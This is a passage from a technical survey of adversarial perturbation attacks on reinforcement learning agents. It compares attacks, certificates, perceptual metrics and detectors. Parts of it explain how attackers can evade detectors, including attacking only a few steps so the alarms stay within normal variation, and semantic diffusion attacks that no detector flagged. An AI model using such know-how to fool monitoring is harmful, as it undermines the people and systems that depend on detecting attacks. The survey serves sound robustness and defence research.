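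Taking the worst of many results introduces a smaller error in the other direction. If 21 attackers were equally strong, one would still have the lowest measured return by chance, and its result would overstate the damage. Rerunning the selected attacker on new episodes removes this bias.

#### A stronger attack in 2026

He and colleagues' own attack, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), learns from 40,000 recorded games in which other attacks perturbed the victim or a substitute. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes the recent states, actions and perturbations as input and outputs the next perturbation. During training, the method estimates each perturbation's "advantage", which is how much more damage it does than is typical in that state, and steers the network towards those with a high advantage. Producing one perturbation in Breakout takes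 about 2 milliseconds, compared with 19 for advRL-GAN.

With full access, AAT cut the four Breakout victims' scores from 356–427 points to 6–8. He et al. report an improvement of about 3% over earlier attacks that learn from reward. In Breakout, the average gain in relative loss over the best of those attacks is only 2.8 percentage points, yet the PPO victim kept 6.88 points instead of 34.32, a fifth as many. When all attacks bring the return close to its minimum, their relative losses are nearly the same, and the remaining return is more informative.

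He and colleagues report standard deviations over ten runs, which help show whether differences between attacks are due to chance. Without access to the DQN victim's weights, AAT left it with 28.32 ± 6.21 points and advRL-GAN left it with 40.60 ± 9.56. This difference is 3.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With full access to the A3C victim, the two attacks left it with 8.21 ± 3.51 and 9.11 ± 2.56 points respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

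Other parts of the comparison are weaker. AAT has an L2 budget of 1.5 per step in Atari games, about nine times Huang and colleagues' limit at ε = 0.001 if both use a 0-to-1 brightness scale. The tables of returns omit the size of each attack's perturbations, so they can't be used to compare damage at a given size. In Seaquest, the average returns under the gradient sign method are identical to two decimal places with and without access for three of the four victims, though their standard deviations differ. The same is true of the attack on random frames. This looks like a copying error, so those rows can't be used to judge how AAT compares without access.

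The rerun of advRL-GAN by He and colleagues used different A3C victims from Yu and Sun's, and the attack had to go through a substitute. The attack still reduced reward by 77% of the possible range in Pong and 88% in Breakout, compared with 79% and 89% in the original. The damage Yu and Sun reported therefore seems reproducible, despite the problems with their tables.

### Certificates: a guaranteed return

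An attack gives a lower bound on the most reward a victim can lose, while a certificate proves an upper bound that holds for any attack within a budget.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtain certificates by adding random noise to the victim's input. At every step, the victim receives the observation plus fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each value. The budget $B$ covers the whole episode:

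$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

With $B = 1$, the attacker can make one perturbation of L2 size 1, a hundred of size 0.1 or 1,250 of size 0.028. The guarantee holds for all of these, so it covers an attacker who waits for a critical moment as well as one who attacks on every step. Under Lee and colleagues' look-ahead budget, which adds up the sizes themselves, the hundred perturbations of size 0.1 would total 10.

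The noise makes clean and attacked observations hard to tell apart, which limits how much any perturbation can change the victim's behaviour. Methods from image classification can't be applied directly, because an attacker who watches the game can choose later perturbations in response to how earlier noise affected it. Kumar and colleagues prove that the guarantee only has to withstand one simple attacker, who spends the entire budget on a single value at the first step. That reduces the problem to comparing two bell curves of width σ whose centres are $B$ apart. If the victim reaches some return $g$ with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it still reaches $g$ with probability at least

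$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p$ is 99%, the guaranteed probability is 91% for $B = \sigma$, 63% for $B = 2\sigma$ and 25% for $B = 3\sigma$. Repeating the calculation for many values of $g$ gives a lower bound on the average return.

Earlier certificates proved that the victim's action, or its Q-value, stays stable at each step. A proof that no action changes also protects the total reward, but it fails if the attacker can change even one action. Policy smoothing guarantees a minimum average total reward even if some actions change, which suits a game like Pong, where many actions don't affect the outcome. In Pong and a pole-balancing task, this minimum was higher than the total reward undefended agents got under a practical attack.

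This guarantee requires a lot of noise. In an observation of 28,224 values, the noise has an L2 size of about 168σ at every step, yet the guarantee is already weak when the attacker's budget for the whole episode is 3σ. Huang and colleagues' dense attack at ε = 0.001 has an L2 size of only 0.168 per step, but over a game of 1,250 steps it uses a budget of 5.9. Guaranteeing even the 63% above against this attack would take noise with a standard deviation of about 3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and no agent could see the ball through that much noise. An episode budget is much better suited to attacks on a few steps than to faint attacks on all of them.

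Later work changes what the certificate covers. *CROP* (2021) bounds the average return and also percentiles, such as the return that the victim exceeds in 90% of games. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the bound on the average directly by optimisation instead of working through many thresholds. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) report in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* that this method also handles L1 and L0 budgets. An L0 certificate suits attacks that change a few pixels by any amount.

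Li, Panda and Xiang themselves certify a risk-averse score,

$$U = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which is roughly the average return $G$ minus a penalty for its variance. A Pong victim that wins by 20 half the time and loses by 20 otherwise has an average of 0, but with β = −0.1 its score is about −13. Training agents to be risk-averse generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large budgets. Beyond a certain point, the agents became too cautious and the bounds fell again.

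An attack gives an upper bound on an agent's worst-case average reward and a certificate gives a lower one. If a smoothed Pong agent averages 5 under the strongest known attack and has a certified average of −3, its worst-case average lies between −3 and 5. Both results must be for the same smoothed agent and the same perturbation budget. A certificate for an L2 budget over an episode can't be compared with an attack that has an L-infinity limit at each step without converting one budget into the other.

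### What a comparable report must state

Researchers can compare a result with their own only if they know how the tester measured perturbation size, damage and the attacker's access. The table lists the details they need, with Yu and Sun's Breakout result as an example.

| Item | What to state | advRL-GAN in Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Which norm, whether it is a sum or a mean, and whether it covers a step or an episode | L1; the other entries imply a mean per value over attacked steps |
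| Scaling | The range of the input values | 0 to 1 |
| Values changed | The share that changes by more than each of several thresholds | Not given |
| Steps attacked | The number, with the lengths of clean and attacked episodes | Every step; no lengths |
| Access | What the attacker knows, and how much it trains on the victim | Action probabilities and rewards; 800,000 training steps |
| Baselines | Returns without an attack, under random noise of the same size, and at the realistic floor | No attack and six other attacks, but no random noise |
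| Spread | The number of games and training runs, with a standard deviation or confidence interval | "10 trials", no spread |

Random noise is the baseline that papers most often leave out, though it is the easiest to run. In Li, Lv and colleagues' tests, it lowered the HalfCheetah agent's reward by 585 points but the Walker2d agent's by only 34. An attack that lowered each agent's reward by 585 points would therefore be no more damaging than noise for HalfCheetah, but much more damaging than noise for Walker2d.

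A defended agent also needs a baseline return measured with the defence on and no attack. In Mohan and colleagues' highway task, the SAC agent scores about 1.00 under every attack without a defence, and about 0.31 with a defence that clips unusual observations. Without the extra baseline, a reader would attribute this drop to the attacks, when the defence probably caused it.

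## Whether small or sparse changes are hard to notice

By most of the measures above, an attack is better if it does the same damage with a smaller perturbation. The usual reason is stealth. Huang and colleagues describe the limit on size as "intended to make it less noticeable to a human observer". Tekgul and colleagues conclude from the small size of their own perturbations that people are less likely to spot them. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

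1. An attack does less harm if somebody notices it, because they can stop the victim or switch to a backup.
2. A smaller or rarer perturbation is less likely to be noticed.
3. Norms, pixel counts and attack rates measure how small or rare a perturbation is.
4. So if two attacks do equal damage, the one with the lower score is the more serious threat.

Noticing an attack helps only if it happens in time. There is plenty of time in Pong, where one victim agent tested by Tekgul and colleagues lost all ten games under each of five attacks, but none when a detector's alarm suspended play. There is no time to respond when a car leaves the road after one wrong turn of the wheel. The bigger problem with calling a change "less likely to be noticed" is that this depends on who or what is looking.

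### What a person would see

Someone watching the Pong screen wouldn't see any perturbation, however large, because the attacker changes only the victim's input. If the attacker added a bright fake ball, the viewer would see only the paddle missing the real ball. A perturbation's appearance matters only if a person inspects the victim's input or the attacker alters the scene itself.

Suppose somebody does inspect the input. The table compares a single bright pixel with a faint haze over a whole Pong observation.

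| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value flipped from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Every value changed by 0.001 | 28,224 | 28.2 | 0.168 | 0.001 | no |

The bright pixel is the smaller perturbation under L0 and L1, although it is the only one a person could see. Huang and colleagues recommend the L1 attack for cases where the changes don't need to be imperceptible.

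L-infinity handles this pair correctly but can overstate how noticeable movement is. If a white paddle 2 pixels wide and 8 tall moves one pixel sideways on a black background, 16 pixels switch between black and white. The L-infinity size is then 1, the largest possible, but the picture looks almost the same.

Few studies have tested whether people notice the changes. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) showed ten people an introductory video of two simple control tasks, a pole balanced on a cart and a pendulum. The participants then watched clips with and without attacks, and judged whether each showed the same system as the introduction. They knew nothing about adversarial attacks, but they identified standard norm-limited attacks with high accuracy. They probably noticed the motion, because a jittering pole looks wrong even if each frame is plausible. Observations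 in these tasks contain only a few numbers, and the main tests allowed an L2 change of 0.2 per step, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would notice faint noise on an Atari screen.

### Measuring appearance instead of size

Perceptual metrics are meant to measure how different two images look. LPIPS passes both images through an image recognition network and compares the network's internal activations. A lower distance means the images are more similar. Korkmaz used LPIPS in the 2023 experiments on simple image changes, which need no knowledge of the victim. The table compares the Carlini-Wagner attack with blurring and with a slight change of perspective, which moves the corners of the image by one to three pixels. It gives losses as shares of the possible range.

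| Game | Carlini-Wagner: loss | LPIPS | Perspective: loss | LPIPS | Blur: loss | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 98.2% | 0.066 | 99.8% | 0.040 | 97.9% | 0.167 |
| JamesBond | 45.1% | 0.262 | 86.5% | 0.012 | 63.5% | 0.071 |
| Pong | 99.5% | 0.613 | 99.6% | 0.014 | 100% | 0.035 |
| Riverraid | 92.8% | 0.271 | 96.8% | 0.042 | 94.6% | 0.144 |
| TimePilot | 56.7% | 0.134 | 62.4% | 0.044 | 58.9% | 0.201 |

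In all five games, the change of perspective did at least as much damage as the Carlini-Wagner attack and had a smaller LPIPS distance (44 times smaller in Pong). Blurring was less consistent, with a larger distance than Carlini-Wagner in BankHeist and TimePilot. Korkmaz takes these results as a reason to doubt that norms measure imperceptibility at all.

I'd be cautious about the Pong figure because LPIPS was tested against people's judgements of photographs, not of 84 by 84 pixel game screens. Faint noise on Pong's flat background may affect the LPIPS network more than it affects a viewer.

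The ranking also depends on the size of the attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured similar changes in Freeway and also used SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and is 1 for identical images.

| Change to the frame | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 1/255 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
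| Rotation by one degree | 0.035 | 0.824 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.074 | 0.605 |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 15/255 | 0.167 | 0.746 |

With a budget of 1/255, the frame altered by the gradient attack looks far more like the original than the rotated or shifted frame does. With a budget of 15/255, it is the most altered of the four by LPIPS, but the shifted frame is the most altered by SSIM. Even when a perceptual metric replaces a norm, the choice of metric can therefore reverse the ranking.

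Sun, Liu and colleagues also dispute Korkmaz's claim that the simple changes are imperceptible. They accept that small ones are, but argue that people can easily see the three-degree rotation Korkmaz used in Pong. Their evidence is a figure, and neither paper reports asking viewers whether they could see the changes.

### Rounding and physical delivery

Rounding to the brightness levels of an 8-bit image erases the faintest perturbations but not larger ones.

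| Change per value | In brightness levels | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.08 | gone |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | gone |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | one level |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | three levels |
| 1 | 255 | unchanged |

If values are truncated instead of rounded, upward changes of less than a level disappear, but a downward change of 0.001 becomes a full level, about four times its intended size.

Many of the most striking results use budgets between 0.0002 and 0.001, so the attacker has to write numbers directly into the network's input. An attacker with that much access could often do something worse than add faint noise. For these attacks, a lower score means the attacker needs deeper access, which arguably makes the threat less serious.

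Changes too faint for a person to see can also be trivial for a computer to detect. If the software stores frames in 8 bits before scaling them, every clean value is a multiple of 1/255, so one line of code would detect a perturbed value such as 0.501, which is not.

Large sparse changes survive rounding, but if the attacker alters the game screen, the changes must also survive the rest of the image processing. An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels, or about 4.8 for each pixel of the 84 by 84 frame. If the software shrinks the picture by averaging, flipping one screen pixel changes the victim's input by only about 0.2, and fully flipping an input pixel takes a small block of screen pixels. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put paint on a road to confuse a car's lane-following policy. The paint would show up on camera, but anyone standing on the road could see it too.

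Tekgul and colleagues' limit of 0.01 falls between these extremes. It allows changes of about three levels, which are large enough to survive rounding but still faint. Their experiments don't address whether such a pattern would survive being displayed and filmed.

### What statistical detectors measure

Franzmeyer and colleagues define detectability without reference to size. Let $\rho_{\text{clean}}$ be the distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_{\text{attacked}}$ the distribution under attack. Their measure is

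$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,\rho_{\text{attacked}}\big).$$

If this divergence is zero, no detector can do better than guessing, even when the perturbations are large. A good enough detector can detect even an attack with small perturbations if the divergence is large. For long sequences, researchers can only estimate the divergence, so they test particular detectors instead. Franzmeyer and colleagues set one detector to a false alarm rate of 3%, and it flagged standard norm-limited attacks almost every time.

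Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, built a detector that examines one observation at a time. It calculates how sharply the victim's loss curves around the observation $o$:

$$\mathcal{L}(o) = J(o+\eta) - \big[J(o) + \nabla J(o)^{\top}\eta\big].$$

Here $J$ is the loss computed with the victim's preferred action on $o$ as the correct label, and $\eta$ is a small step along the signs of the gradient. The bracketed term is what $J(o+\eta)$ would be if the loss were linear. On clean observations the score is usually negative. An attacker searches near one observation for a point where the loss for a different action is low. Such points tend to have less downward curvature, so their scores are higher. The detector flags any observation whose score is too many standard deviations from the clean average.

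The table gives the share of attacked observations flagged, averaged over seven Atari games, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The elastic-net attack resembles Carlini-Wagner but adds an L1 penalty, which makes its perturbations sparser. The last column is for an older detector that adds random noise to the input and measures how the output changes.

| Attack | Curvature detector | Noise detector |
|---|---|---|
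| Fast gradient sign method | 99.8% | 61.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 85.5% | 3.6% |
| Elastic net (sparser) | 80.0% | 10.1% |

Both detectors caught the crude gradient sign attack much more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. That fits with small changes being harder to detect, though the attacks also differ in how they search. Sparsity had no consistent effect. The curvature detector caught the sparser attack less often than the Carlini-Wagner attack in six of the seven games, while the noise detector caught it more often in all seven.

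Perturbations of the same size aren't always equally easy to detect. Sun, Liu and colleagues tried two detectors that track how far brightness moves between consecutive frames. Both detectors flagged one of three attacks with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 and missed the other two. They flagged every attack with a budget of 15/255, but missed the one-degree rotation and the one-pixel shift. These results cover one game and give only yes-or-no verdicts, not detection rates.

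The argument that rare changes are hard to notice is stronger. Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean observations and 85% of attacked ones, as the curvature detector did for Carlini-Wagner in Pong. A clean game of 1,250 decisions then produces about 12 false alarms, give or take three or four. An attack on every step produces over 1,000 alarms, but an attack on six steps adds only about five, which is within the normal variation. The detector is just as likely to flag each altered observation in the six-step attack, but an operator who only counts alarms would probably not notice it.

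The detector from Tekgul and colleagues learns how often each action follows each of the others in clean games, and raises an alarm if the current game's pattern stays too different for too long. It doesn't examine the observations, so the size of a perturbation affects detection only through the actions that result. It had perfect precision and recall against all five attacks in Pong and in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent in Freeway. It did worse in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions. Tekgul and colleagues designed it for attacks that continue throughout an episode, so these results don't extend to attacks on a few steps.

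He and colleagues ran two detectors on 1,000 observations altered by each attack and treated a low detection rate as a sign of stealth. They found that detectability varied with both the attack and the environment. Their detection rate is the share of attacked observations that were flagged. A detector that flagged every observation, attacked or not, would score 100%, so the rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate.

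### Whether successive observations fit together

A fake ball in Pong may look normal in a single frame, but it is noticeable because no ball was there a moment earlier. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. A network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The victim's policy then processes both the predicted and observed frames, and the detector raises an alarm if the two sets of action probabilities differ too much.

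Lin, Liu and colleagues attacked half of all steps in five Atari games with an L-infinity limit of 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. Their detector generally did better than three others that examine single frames. They counted only perturbations that changed the victim's action, because including failed attacks could distort the measured accuracy.

Altering only a few frames may not help an attacker evade a check that compares each frame with a prediction from earlier frames. A single altered frame differs from a prediction based on clean frames, whereas a continuous attack also alters the frames used to make the prediction.

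Tekgul and colleagues rebuilt this detector for Pong and used the predicted frame to guide the victim after an alarm. With an L-infinity limit of 0.01 for every attack, the victim kept its perfect score of 21 under the fast gradient sign method but fell to about −20 or −21 under two other attacks.

A robot can also detect attacks by comparing its senses. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) checks whether a robot's camera image agrees with its sense of its own body. Although the attacks were confined to a patch in one area of the image, the detector flagged 97.8% and 93.8% of attacked observations for two robot control models, with false alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%.

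### Changes of meaning

Norm limits exclude some changes that may be very hard to notice. Sun, Liu and colleagues use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce false observations that look real. In one example from a driving simulator, the pedestrians at a crossing are missing from the car's view. Sun, Liu and colleagues call a change semantic if the false observation is closest to a real situation other than the one the agent is in. Noise of 15/255 leaves the pedestrians in place, so it isn't a semantic change, although anyone can see it.

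The attack was tested in Freeway on a victim that uses its own diffusion model to remove perturbations. An ordinary agent scores 34.1 in Freeway without an attack.

| Attack | Return | Actions changed | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.167 | 0.746 |
| Semantic: alters details of the true scene | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.001 | 0.999 |
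| Semantic: shows a consistent false scene | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.018 | 0.990 |

Increasing the noise budget fifteenfold barely changed the damage. The semantic attacks, which alter details of the scene, did more harm than either noise attack, and their frames were closer to the originals by both metrics. Neither brightness detector flagged them. Sun, Liu and colleagues also report that these frames scored as the most realistic on a network trained to spot anomalies, but the attack uses that score to guide its images, so this is weaker evidence.

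Semantic changes can also be noticeable. An object that vanishes between two frames breaks continuity, and a consistent false scene can drift so far from reality that one true observation exposes it. Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that no existing attack fully succeeds in changing the meaning of an observation while keeping it consistent with the history and close to the truth.

How far these changes fall outside a norm limit depends on the norm. Erasing the ball in Pong alters a few pixels by a large amount, which breaks an L-infinity limit of 0.01 but could fit within an L0 limit of a few dozen values. The diffusion model redraws the whole frame, so the L0 size of its change is probably large.

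### The case for norms

Norms are easier to reproduce than the measures that might replace them, because anyone with the two observations and the brightness scale can calculate the same number. LPIPS depends on a trained network, and a detection rate depends on the detector, its training data and its threshold. If researchers scored attacks with whichever detector they had, they could hardly compare results.

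Norms also make proofs possible. The certificates for smoothed policies need a stated L2 budget, and Venkatesh and colleagues use an L-infinity limit to track where an agent could be. Suppose the position reported to a robot on a line is wrong by at most 0.5. A report of 5.0 puts the robot between 4.5 and 5.5. After it moves 1 to the right, it is between 5.5 and 6.5. If the next report is 6.8, the robot is between 6.3 and 7.3, and the two ranges overlap only from 6.3 to 6.5. The robot can then choose the action whose worst outcome over that range is least bad. If the next report were 8.0 instead, the ranges would not overlap, so either the attacker had broken the limit or the robot's model of its own motion was wrong.

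The guarantee holds only if the error stays within the assumed limit. If the robot's true position is 5.6 and the attacker reports 6.8, the error of 1.2 exceeds the limit, and the robot rules out its true position. Venkatesh and colleagues state that diffusion-based semantic changes fall outside their model.

Training an agent to resist norm-limited attacks sometimes also protects it against other changes. In Korkmaz's tests on BankHeist, blurring reduced an ordinary agent's performance by 98% of the possible range, but reduced that of an agent trained with Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method by only 0.3%. Rotation and shifting severely reduced both agents' performance, as did blurring for an agent trained with a different robust method.

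A norm is easiest to justify when it describes what the attacker can do rather than what an observer would miss. If a position sensor is never wrong by more than two metres, that is a real L-infinity limit, and engineers can test it. Nobody has similarly tested a limit of 0.001 on the brightness of a Pong screen.
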